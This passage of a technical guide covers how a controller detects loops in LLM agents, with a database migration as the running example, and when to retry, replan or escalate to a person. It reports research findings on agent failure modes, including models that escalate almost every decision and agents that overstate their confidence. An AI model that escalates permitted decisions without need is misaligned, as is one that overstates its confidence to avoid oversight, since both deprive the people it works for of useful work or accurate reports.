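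Comparing the results as well as the calls prevents that mistake. The documentation for OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, describes a detector that flags an action after it has produced the same result four times. Three times is enough if the result is an error, presumably because an agent seldom has a good reason to repeat a failing call unchanged. The detector ignores superficial differences such as timestamps. It also flags three messages in a row without user input or progress, and repeated errors from an overfull context window.

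A rule that compared only error messages would raise an alarm on the third timeout of batch 17, at the same step as the stall counter, even though the executor's calls all differed. But a general message such as "write timed out" can have several causes, so the rule would also interrupt some useful troubleshooting.

An agent can also alternate between two actions, so that no call is identical to the one before it. Suppose the new table has a rule that rejects malformed dates. The executor turns the rule off to load a batch, but a check then fails. It turns the rule back on, and the batch no longer loads. OpenHands flags such a pattern after six cycles, while Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation for a feature of an open-source agent library, shows an alarm after two.

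This pseudocode combines the threshold for identical calls from Fan and colleagues with three rules from OpenHands:

```python
# call = tool name and arguments
# result = the tool's output, without timestamps or IDs
log.append((call, result, failed))

if same_call(log[-5:]):
    alarm("identical calls")
if same_call(log[-3:]) and all_failed(log[-3:]):
    alarm("identical errors")
if same_call(log[-4:]) and same_result(log[-4:]):
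    alarm("identical calls and results")
if two_pairs_alternate(log, cycles=6):
    alarm("alternating actions")
```

The published thresholds differ in what they count:

| System | What must match | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Tool and arguments | 3 in a row | None, as they analysed finished runs |
| OpenDev | Tool and arguments | 3 in the last 20 calls | Warning, then a pause |
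| Fan and colleagues | Tool and arguments | 5 in a row | Reminder, then a stop after 8 failures |
| OpenHands | Action and result | 4, or 3 for errors | Can stop the run |

### Near-identical text

An agent that rewords its plan slightly at every step escapes an exact comparison. Seah and colleagues looked for this with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

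J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They called an agent's reasoning stagnant if this overlap between two successive steps exceeded 75%. This happened in 3.6% of Model F's samples and 55.3% of Model E's. In one run, the agent used exactly the same words on turns 71 and 72 to say that it was giving up because the system didn't respond.

This measure can mislead. Two of the shop executor's thoughts, "Batch 7 matches, so I will copy batch 8 now" and "Batch 8 matches, so I will copy batch 9 now", share eight of ten different words, an overlap of 80%, so normal progress would count as stagnation. The log searches "date error order 70001" and "malformed timestamp row 70001" are for the same thing but share only one of seven different words, or 14%, so the measure could miss the repetition.

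Measures based on reasoning text also become weaker as models write down less of their reasoning. If an agent outputs only a command, there is no reasoning text to compare. OpenHands includes the written thought when it compares two actions, so an agent that rewords its thought before repeating a command may avoid an exact match. The shop should base its alarms on calls and results, and use text similarity only as a reason to look more closely.

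### The same action in the same state

Repeating an action can make sense if something has changed since the last attempt. For example, sending batch 17 again is reasonable after an engineer has freed some disk space. Yu, Ma and colleagues built this idea into LoopRoute, a system they published in *Stop Going in Circles* (November 2026). LoopRoute runs an agent on Jev, a fast and cheap model that scores a list of permitted actions and picks one without writing out its reasoning. When Jev gets into a loop, a language model briefly takes over.

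At each step, LoopRoute computes a *state key*, a fingerprint of selected facts about the situation:

kₜ = Key(oₜ, Fₜ, Aₜ)

Here oₜ is the latest observation, Fₜ is the table of facts confirmed so far and Aₜ is the list of permitted actions. The fields depend on the task. In a household game, they include the agent's location, what it is carrying and which containers are open. The key leaves out the step number and the growing history because these change even when the agent is stuck in a loop.

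LoopRoute then counts how often Jev has taken each action under each key. If Jev proposes an action that it has already taken twice in the same state, LoopRoute blocks the third attempt and hands over to the language model:

```python
key = fingerprint(selected_facts)

if count[key, action] >= 2:
    hand_over_to_language_model(max_actions=2)
else:
    run(action)
    count[key, action] += 1
```

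The language model reads the goal, the facts and the history, takes at most two actions and returns control to Jev. A later loop can trigger another hand-over. In one game, the goal was to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. Jev had put in an uncooled one and then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When Jev proposed examining the microwave for the third time in the same state, the language model opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task at step 34. Without help, it had reached the 100-step limit.

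Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute with seven language models on ALFWorld's household chores, on MapReader, which involves navigation and fetching objects, and on a cooking game. To find out whether blocking repeats was enough, they also tried replacing each repeated action with Jev's next-best choice:

| Test | Jev alone | Jev with repeats blocked | LoopRoute, average | Language model alone, average | Cost saved by LoopRoute compared with the language model alone |
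|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 71% |
| MapReader | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 31% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% | 94.3% | 46% |

Blocking repeats helped, but much less than handing over. On MapReader, blocking cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, but 38% of tasks still failed. Chen and colleagues saw a similar outcome with a program that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker, and its success rate barely changed.

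The timing of the help also seems to matter. LoopRoute's success rate was 99% on MapReader and 86% in the cooking game. When the language model GLM-5.3 instead took over at random moments, for about the same total number of actions, the rates were 74% and 75%. The random version also returned control after one action rather than two, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

The same rule improved the results of five other fast models. One of them, Laya, solved none of the MapReader tasks alone and 88% with LoopRoute. But Laya needed so much help that the language model received 1,763 requests, slightly more than the 1,740 needed when the language model did all the tasks itself.

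The cooking game shows that a loop detector can't be relied on to prevent irreversible mistakes. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 games alone but only 83 as Jev's helper. In each of the 17 failures, Jev took an irreversible action that lost the game. Deleting the shop's old table would also be irreversible, so the controller has to block it through permissions rather than rely on detecting repeated actions.

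These games supply a clear description of the state and a list of permitted actions. At the shop, the engineer would have to choose which fields make up the key, such as the current plan step, the number of verified rows, the free disk space and whether ordering is paused. If the key included the time, no state would recur, so the rule would never raise an alarm. If it left out disk space, a sensible retry of batch 17 after a cleanup would look like another repeat.

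### Harmless repeats and disguised loops

A backup can take half an hour, and the executor may check every minute whether it has finished. Each call is the same and returns "running", so even a rule that compares results raises a false alarm after four minutes. A rule that looks for matching calls can also miss a real loop. For example, the executor may keep searching the error log without finding anything new, but the rule doesn't detect the repetition because the search wording changes each time.

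| What the executor does | Same call 3 times in 20 | Same call and result 4 times in a row | Same action a third time in the same state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends batch 17 and gets the same timeout | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Counts rows after each batch, and the count rises | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Asks whether the backup has finished | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm, unless the key includes the backup's size |
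| Rewords a search and gets the same lines | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Rules that ignore results could often raise false alarms. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 29.9% of repeated calls by the untrained Qwen3-8B returned new information.

Exempting status checks from the rules would stop the false alarms, but then a frozen backup could keep the agent waiting all night. Giving the executor a single "wait for backup" tool with its own time limit is safer. The status message could also include the number of bytes written, so that repeated checks return the same result only when the backup is frozen.

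To catch the reworded searches, the controller can compare the results instead of the calls. Three searches that return the same lines are suspicious, however the agent phrased them. This rule needs an exception for empty results, because an agent that looks for a file in five places may correctly find nothing in the first four.

### Setting the threshold from recorded runs

The engineer can test a threshold on old logs without calling a model or touching the database:

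1. Collect complete logs from rehearsals on a copy of the database, including both successful and failed runs.
2. Have a person mark where each loop begins, using the verified row count to confirm that progress stopped.
3. Run the detector through every log at several thresholds.
4. Count the false alarms, the missed loops and the steps lost between the start of each loop and the alarm.

Some published counts show what such a replay can reveal. Yu and colleagues report how many of Jev's runs without help contained the same action in the same state at least three times:

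| Test | Failed runs with such a repeat | Successful runs with such a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 30 of 30 | 14 of 104 |
| MapReader | 61 of 61 | 3 of 39 |
| Cooking | 44 of 46 | 7 of 54 |

The rule would have flagged nearly every failure, but it would also have raised an alarm in 8 to 13% of the successful runs. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because an agent can get into a loop, escape and still finish. The person in step 2 should therefore mark loops rather than just failed runs. Most other agents fail for more varied reasons than Jev, so the shop's detector would probably catch a smaller share of failures.

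The right threshold depends on the cost of each error. Suppose the shop has 50 rehearsal logs, of which ten contain a loop. A false alarm costs three minutes of replanning, a lost step costs two minutes, and a missed loop costs an hour before a hard limit stops it. With invented counts, the replay might give:

| Identical calls before an alarm | False alarms | Missed loops | Steps lost | Total cost |
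|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 62 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 52 minutes |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 135 minutes |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 49 | 278 minutes |

Three is the best threshold here. If each false alarm woke an engineer and took up 45 minutes, five would be better, at 177 minutes compared with 220 for three. The engineer should choose the threshold using some of the logs and check it on the rest, because the best setting for one set of runs may be best partly by luck.

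A replay can't show how the agent would have behaved after the alarm. In a live test on 60 tasks, Yu and colleagues let LoopRoute hand over after one, two or three earlier uses of the same action in the same state:

| Earlier uses before a hand-over | Tasks solved | Requests to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 1,006 |
| 2 | 53 | 833 |
| 3 | 47 | 975 |

Waiting for a third use took more requests than waiting for two, perhaps because help came later and there was more to repair by then. The shop should therefore use the replay to narrow the choice to two or three thresholds, then try those on a copy of the database.

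A live test also shows whether the response to an alarm works. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic data, reports that a program detected repeated tool calls and prompted the model to write its summary instead. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and a cap on the number of calls ended the other two.

### Finding unbounded loops before the agent runs

Since every detector misses some loops, an agent also needs a hard limit on steps, time or money. That limit can be missing or ineffective without anyone noticing. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's source code for *infinite agentic loops*, which are cycles that can keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit.

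IAL-Scan first translates the code into a common list of facts, such as loops, model calls, additions to the history, exits and limits. It needs this step because agent frameworks can hide cycles. For example, two agents may pass a task back and forth without any visible loop in the code. IAL-Scan then connects the facts in a graph and looks for paths that return to their starting point. It discards cycles that are normally harmless, such as those that page through a list of results.

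Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, because the model may never produce that output. A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't count either if an outer loop can restart that agent. The plan counter in VeriMAP's pseudocode is also ineffective, because the program resets it after every failed plan.

One of the confirmed cases closely resembles the shop's planning stage. A program requested a plan from a model and retried whenever it couldn't read the response or rejected the plan, with no limit on attempts. A model that kept returning malformed plans could have run up costs indefinitely.

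Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms all had a limit that IAL-Scan hadn't detected. Retries without a cap were the most common pattern, with 17 cases, followed by unlimited tool calls with 16 and conversations between agents with 14.

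The number of loops IAL-Scan missed is harder to determine. The researchers found seven by checking places that only a coding agent or a plain language model had flagged, but all three methods may have overlooked others. The model's filtering also varied, keeping 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases in two repeat runs on the same candidates. A team could avoid these losses by reviewing all the candidates itself, though four out of five in this study were false alarms.

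IAL-Scan works only on Python code for eight frameworks, and it can't detect whether an agent is making progress. If the shop's executor had a limit of 200 steps, IAL-Scan would accept the code, but the executor could still keep sending batch 17 until it had used all 200.

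## Deciding when to retry, replan or escalate

A stall detector's alarm shows that the agent has stopped making progress, but not why. The controller can then retry the failed action, have the planner write a new plan, pass the task to a stronger model, call a person or stop the run. Magentic-One replans when its stall counter passes the limit, and LoopRoute brings in a language model. Either response will suit some stalls and waste time on others.

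### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | Example from the order-table job | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A passing tool fault | Another program has locked the new table for a minute | Wait, then retry |
| A wrong plan | The plan converts dates after the copy, but the new table accepts only converted dates | Replan |
| Too weak a model | The executor's date conversion keeps failing a test, although the error message explains the fault | Use a stronger model |
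| Missing permission | The disk is full and the agent can't add space | Call a person |
| Missing information | Some orders are dated 03/04, which could mean 3 April or 4 March | Call a person |
| No time left | Eight batches remain at ten to six | Stop and leave the old table live |

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested whether it helps to match the response to the type of fault. They simulated 100 tasks and injected faults such as timeouts, malformed outputs and outdated data. One controller inferred the type of fault and chose a response to suit it, another always retried, and a third always replanned. With one recovery attempt allowed, the matching controller completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for replanning and 85.3% for retrying. With five attempts, all three completed at least 99%,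 so a good diagnosis matters most when only a few attempts are allowed.

These results probably overstate the benefit, because Babu and Agrawal designed the responses for the same types of fault they injected. In a smaller test where a live model chose the tools, all three controllers completed every task.

The error message gives a first clue to the cause. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a test environment in which timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on half of retries, while refused permissions and missing logins never clear. These rates are settings chosen for the test, and real timeouts can be permanent too.

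Temporary faults may also be rarer than builders expect. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 57,240 discussion threads about open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Among the failures whose duration was clear, 91.3% recurred on every call until someone fixed the cause, and fewer than 1% cleared by themselves. People seldom report a fault that has already gone away, so the true share of temporary faults is probably higher.

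Iannillo and colleagues then injected faults in these proportions into runs by two open models. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as the one with 20 billion, which suggests that using a bigger model does little to compensate for broken tools.

In the order-table job, a retry was reasonable after batch 17's first timeout. But if a check confirms the planner's later guess that the disk is full, and the agent has no permission to add space, another retry, plan or model won't help. In that case, the controller should escalate to a person immediately, even if it has counted few stalls.

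An agent that misdiagnoses a failure can waste many steps repairing the wrong problem. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that used 2025 models. Once a run was past the point where the agent might have recovered, only 18% of agents stopped promptly. Another 24% mainly repaired the wrong problem and accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. One agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant only that a program for running commands as an administrator was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a directory and created it in the wrong place.

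The agents' misuse of information they already had caused 57.9% of the decisive errors, while a lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8%. The controller should therefore have the planner recheck its assumptions before it calls a stronger, more expensive model. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12, so a long repair is another clue that the agent may not recover.

### Retrying without repeating the effect

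A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. The new database may have written all, part or none of batch 17, so sending the batch again could create duplicate orders. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a program that checks the state of the external system before it allows a retry. The program produced substantially fewer duplicate effects than blind retries did, and task success stayed high. The shop's controller could look up which of batch 17's order numbers are already in the new table and send only the rest.

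Another protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. If the same key arrives twice, the receiving system carries out the request only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if such a key covers it or there is proof that the first call never ran.

Models can choose the wrong key when they have more than one. In one test, Liu and colleagues gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Alternative key string" in the prompt, but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

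Models also differ in how readily they retry. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 71.8% of the calls that timed out, while GPT-OSS 20B repeated none. Putting retries in the controller is safer, because it can wait, check for partial results and attach the same key to every attempt. Some agent frameworks already have a retry feature. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on reflecting between attempts.

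Each failed retry makes it less likely that the fault is temporary. Suppose half of the shop's timeouts come from temporary faults, which clear on half of retries, and the rest come from faults that never clear. The first retry works 25% of the time. If it fails, the chance that the fault is temporary drops from one in two to one in three, so the second retry works 17% of the time. If that fails too, the third works 10% of the time, and the fourth, if needed, less than 6%.

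### Ready-made sequences of responses

Some products respond more strongly as repeats accumulate. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* documentation describes an agent toolkit that counts repeated calls and has a threshold for each response. With the recommended settings, the toolkit records the problem when the count reaches 2, refuses to run the call at 3 and ends the run at 6. Engineers can add other responses, including a warning message or one turn on a stronger model.

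An example in the documentation brings in the stronger model at 3, blocks the call at 5 and stops at 8. It limits cost by allowing the stronger model at most two turns per conversation. The documentation also warns against blocking calls without setting a stopping point, because a model could keep proposing the blocked call.

Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes a simpler sequence for LiteLLM, which distributes requests among models. With the settings shown, LiteLLM moves a task to the next stronger model if the newest tool call has repeated or failed at least three times in the last six calls. It checks again on later turns and returns the task to the cheaper model when the newest call no longer meets this condition.

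Neither sequence diagnoses the cause of a failure or includes a person. If the disk is full, either one could switch to a stronger model, which would cost more and get the same timeout. The shop's controller could first check whether it lacks permission or information, and call a person if it does. Otherwise it could retry twice, replan, try a stronger model and then call a person. It should skip any step that costs more than it is likely to save.

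### When to ask about an uncertain decision

An agent can face an uncertain decision even when it isn't stuck. Suppose the executor reads 03/04 as 3 April and has a probability p of being right. An engineer could settle the matter for $30 of working time. A wrong reading would cost $300, mostly for correcting invoices. Acting therefore costs (1 − p) × $300 on average, and asking costs $30. Asking is cheaper when:

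c_review < (1 − p) × c_error

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p < 1 − c_review / c_error = 1 − 30/300 = 0.9

If the executor has an 80% chance of being right, acting costs $60 on average, so it should escalate to a person. At 95%, the average cost falls to $15, so it should go ahead.

This assumes that the engineer is always right. If the engineer is right with probability q, asking adds an expected error cost of (1 − q) × c_error, and the threshold becomes q − c_review / c_error. If the engineer is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

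The threshold also depends heavily on the cost of an error. If a mistake would cost less than $30, the agent should never ask. If it would cost $30,000, the threshold is 0.999. The shop will never have enough data to tell a 99.8% chance from a 99.95% one, so it should use a gate or require a person's approval for decisions of that size, such as deleting the old table.

### How models make this choice themselves

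*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold and compares it with the behaviour of eight models. The main tasks were to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

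The prompt included a simple rule and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. By varying this accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could estimate each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its decisions:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
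| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even at perfect accuracy. Model size didn't predict how readily a model escalated. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than GPT-5-nano.

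The prompts gave no costs in this part of the study, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a model with a fixed threshold will suit only some jobs. At the shop, a model that behaved like GPT-5-mini would usually act on a decision with a 60% chance of being right, even though acting would cost $120 on average and asking would cost $30. One that behaved like Llama 3.3 70B would ask about nearly everything.

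DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer how accurate it thought it was. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

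Overconfidence lowers the agent's effective threshold. If the shop's executor overstates its chance of success by 15 points, a threshold of 90% lets it act when the true chance is 75%. The expected cost of an error is then $75, more than twice the cost of asking.

To see whether models could follow a threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them that an error cost four times as much as escalating. The right threshold was therefore 75%. These are the shares of decisions in which the models correctly chose whether to act or escalate:

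| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt and calculating the expected cost. The model chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which they had left out of training. But when they removed the accuracy figure, the model filled in a made-up one, usually between 75% and 85%. On the two tasks they checked, it then chose correctly in about 84% of cases overall, but in only 48 to 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating.

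The training taught the model the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. A controller can do the arithmetic in one line of code, but the shop still has to find a reliable value for p. The study also covered only single decisions with two possible answers, so it doesn't show how these models would behave after several failures during a long run.

### When another attempt is worth its cost

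After a stall, the controller has to choose between calling a person now and making one more attempt first. Let c be the cost of an attempt, s its chance of ending the stall and H the cost of calling a person. An attempt followed by a call if it fails costs c + (1 − s)H on average, while calling immediately costs H. The attempt is worthwhile when:

c < s × H

Suppose an attempt costs the shop $2 and a call costs $30. The chance of success must then exceed 2/30, or 0.067. A stall here means that the stall counter has ended the loop, and an attempt means the controller's next automatic response, such as a new plan. With these illustrative success rates from rehearsal logs, the controller should call a person after the fourth stall:

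| Stalls so far | Chance that the next attempt works | Expected saving | Decision at $2 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $12.00 | Try again |
| 2 | 0.20 | $6.00 | Try again |
| 3 | 0.08 | $2.40 | Try again |
| 4 | 0.03 | $0.90 | Call a person |

From the first stall onward, this policy costs $17.41 on average, compared with $30 for calling a person immediately. Calling after the third stall would cost $17.60, so the exact stopping point makes little difference here. A small log wouldn't contain enough data to determine it anyway. If 2 of 25 third stalls ended after another attempt, the observed rate would be 0.08, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.26.

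Success rates often fall like this because the easy cases are resolved first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an older result that GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

Looking one step ahead is enough if each attempt is less likely to succeed than the last, because an attempt that isn't worthwhile now won't become worthwhile later. The rule can fail when an attempt gathers information. Suppose checking the disk has a 3% chance of ending the stall but raises the next attempt's chance to 50%. Under the rule, the controller would call a person for $30, even though making both attempts first would cost $18.49 on average. The controller should therefore treat a diagnosis and the repair that follows it as one attempt.

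An attempt can also do damage. If h is the chance of harm and D is its cost, the condition becomes:

c + h × D < s × H

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of causing $300 of damage, for example by sending duplicate orders to the warehouse. This adds $3 to the attempt's expected cost and raises the required chance of success to 5/30, or 0.167, so the controller should now call a person after the third stall. If the chance of damage is 5%, the required chance of success rises to 0.567, and the controller should call after the first stall.

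The shop could also stop and repeat the migration the next night, since the old table stays live until the switch. This may be cheaper than calling a person. If the delay costs only $20, H becomes $20, the required chance rises to 0.10, and the agent should stop after the third stall.

The decision to retry or escalate also depends on the time of night. An engineer called at midnight has six hours to free some disk space, but one called at half past five may have to abandon the migration. Near the deadline, the agent should weigh the benefit of another attempt against the time it takes away from whoever has to fix the problem.

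### Handing over before the answer is finished

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies similar reasoning while a model is still writing its answer. At any of T steps, a small "junior" model can hand over to a stronger "senior" model, rather than to a person. After each step, a formula estimates the chance that the junior's finished answer would be correct, using signals such as how uncertain the junior is about the next word.

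The estimate, B, starts from the junior's usual success rate, and each signal raises or lowers it:

log(Bₜ / (1 − Bₜ)) = log(B₀ / (1 − B₀)) + λ(e₁) + … + λ(eₜ)

Here e is a signal, and λ(e) is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in correct answers to its frequency in wrong ones. Engineers have to learn these values from answers already marked right or wrong, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

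Let κ be the cost of each further step by the junior, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer and q the senior's chance of being right. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average. Finishing the answer costs (T − t)κ + (1 − Bₜ)L. Handing over is cheaper when:

Bₜ < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

If the senior is always right and no steps remain, this becomes Bₜ < 1 − γ/L, the same rule as for an uncertain decision. The last term raises the threshold early on, when handing over would avoid many more steps.

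The formula leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence, so following it can mean handing over too soon. In Shaikh's simulation, the threshold at the first step was 0.83 but the junior's usual success rate was 0.60, so most tasks went to the senior almost immediately. Shaikh therefore also calculates an optimal schedule by working backwards from the last step and comparing handing over at each point with the expected value of continuing.

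| Policy in the simulation | Correct answers | Tasks handed over | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 |
| Optimal schedule | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 |

Costs are scaled so that a wrong answer costs 1. The simulation used the theory's assumptions, including independent signals, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether the method is useful on real tasks.

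Shaikh also proves a limit on *regret*, the extra cost of using an imperfect estimate B̂ instead of the best estimate B that the signals allow. For a choice at one step between handing over and finishing, at the formula's threshold:

regret ≤ L × E|B − B̂|

An estimation error changes the decision only if B and B̂ fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then L times the distance from B to the threshold, which is at most L times the gap between B and B̂. If a wrong answer costs $300 and the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, the extra cost averages at most $15 per decision. At any other threshold, the bound needs an additional term.

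Confident errors are hard to catch because their signals resemble those of correct answers. A higher threshold would catch some of them, but it would also hand over many correct answers. Shaikh simulated the problem by giving 30% of the wrong answers the signals of correct ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the junior needed just as much help.

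A small experiment tested handovers between two real models on 257 programming tasks. A Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of the tasks alone, and a larger model with 7 billion solved 80.9%. Handing over from the smaller model to the larger one in the middle of an answer solved 74.7%, and the two together generated slightly fewer tokens than the smaller model did alone. Waiting for the smaller model to finish before deciding whether to hand over took 44% more output for about the same accuracy.

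The saving is smaller than it looks, because the experiment priced the senior model's output the same as the junior model's. It also used one pair of very small models and a fixed threshold, so it didn't test the optimal schedule. The senior model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior model got wrong, and a person or a different tool might have helped more with those 43.

### Finding a probability to put into the rules

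The easiest way to get a probability of success is to ask the agent, but its answer may be far too high in the middle of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, the models put their chance of success at 77% on average, but their actual success rate was 31%.

Halfway through a run, stated confidence also distinguished poorly between good and bad runs, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 (chance is 0.5). By the end, the average was 0.85. Li and colleagues think the halfway score was low because the agents kept changing direction, on average 8.5 times per run on one benchmark, so their confidence often referred to a line of research they later dropped.

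Restarting a run after it finished with low confidence worked better than interrupting it midway, and took a similar number of steps. A research agent can start again without undoing anything, but the shop's agent has already changed a database. The shop's migration is closer to the command-line tasks in the same study, where confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Confidence is therefore somewhat useful during a migration, but not reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding whether to call a person.

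Other signals may be more reliable. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several ways to predict success and found that the probabilities a model assigned to its own words were the weakest predictor. Patterns across the whole run usually did better. Measurements of the model's internal activity did best in all nine combinations of model and test, but customers of commercial models seldom have access to that activity.

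Training can make an agent's stated confidence more honest. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model at each step according to its stated confidence, c, and the final outcome, Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

A model earns the highest expected reward by stating the true chance of success. On household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The model also got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail, and the rule for stalls depends on telling attempts apart. In another text game, the model did get better at telling attempts apart during the first few steps.

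The shop can correct the executor's stated probabilities with its own records. If the executor stated a probability of about 0.95 that it was right in each of 40 rehearsal decisions, and it was right in 32, the controller should treat 0.95 as 0.80. It would then ask the engineer about the ambiguous date, because 0.80 is below the threshold of 0.9. This correction can't distinguish a wrong decision from a right one when the executor gave both the same probability.

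The success rates for stalls should also come from records, sorted by cause. Suppose the logs contain 50 first stalls, 25 from a locked table and 25 from a refused permission. The next attempt ended 20 of them, all caused by locked tables. The controller should then retry when the table is locked, with a 0.80 chance of success, and call a person as soon as the database refuses permission. The overall rate of 0.40 would have favoured retrying in both cases.

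## Handing the task to a person

When the controller calls a person, it has to stop the agent without leaving the shop in a worse state. It also has to explain the problem to someone who may have just woken up and knows nothing about batch 17.

### Pausing and resuming

The controller can carry out the hand-over in five steps:

1. Stop issuing actions and find out what the last one did. After a timeout, this means checking which of the batch's orders reached the new table.
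2. Put the shop into a state that can last for hours. If ordering is paused, reopen it on the old table.
3. Save the accepted plan, the current step, the verified row count, the task ledger and the keys of any unfinished requests, all outside the model's context.
4. Send a note that says what is done, what failed, what the person has to decide and by when.
5. When the answer arrives, measure the state again and continue from there.

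The second step depends on where the agent stalls. The agent can wait during the copy because ordering is still open. But ordering is paused during step s4, and the ten-minute limit would pass before the engineer could start work.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research system that regularly saves its agents' internal state, so a user can pause a session and resume it later with a message. The shop needs more than a saved session, because its database keeps changing while the agent waits. Customers may have edited orders that the agent already copied, or the engineer may have added space to the wrong disk. The controller should check the free space and recount the verified rows before it runs anything. If the answer changes the plan, the new plan has to go back to the verifier.

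The agent should also apply the person's answer only to the question in the note. If the question was about disk space, a reply of "Continue" doesn't authorise the switch to the new database.

### The note for the order-table job

If a check confirms that the disk is full, the controller could send this:

```text
ORDER MIGRATION PAUSED AT 01:50
DECISION NEEDED BY 04:15

Shop now:  Open, using the old table. Customers are unaffected.
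Done:      80,000 of 120,000 rows copied and checked against
           the old table (batches 1 to 16).
Not done:  Batches 17 to 24, late orders, final comparison,
           switch to the new database.
Failed:    Batch 17 timed out three times: whole, in five parts
           and over a new connection. None of its rows arrived.
Cause:     The new database's disk is full (checked at 01:48).
           The agent has no permission to add space.
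Decide:    A. Add at least 1 GB to that disk, then reply A.
           B. Stop for tonight. Reply B.
           C. Something else. Describe it in your reply.
No reply:  The run ends at 04:15. The shop stays on the old table.
```

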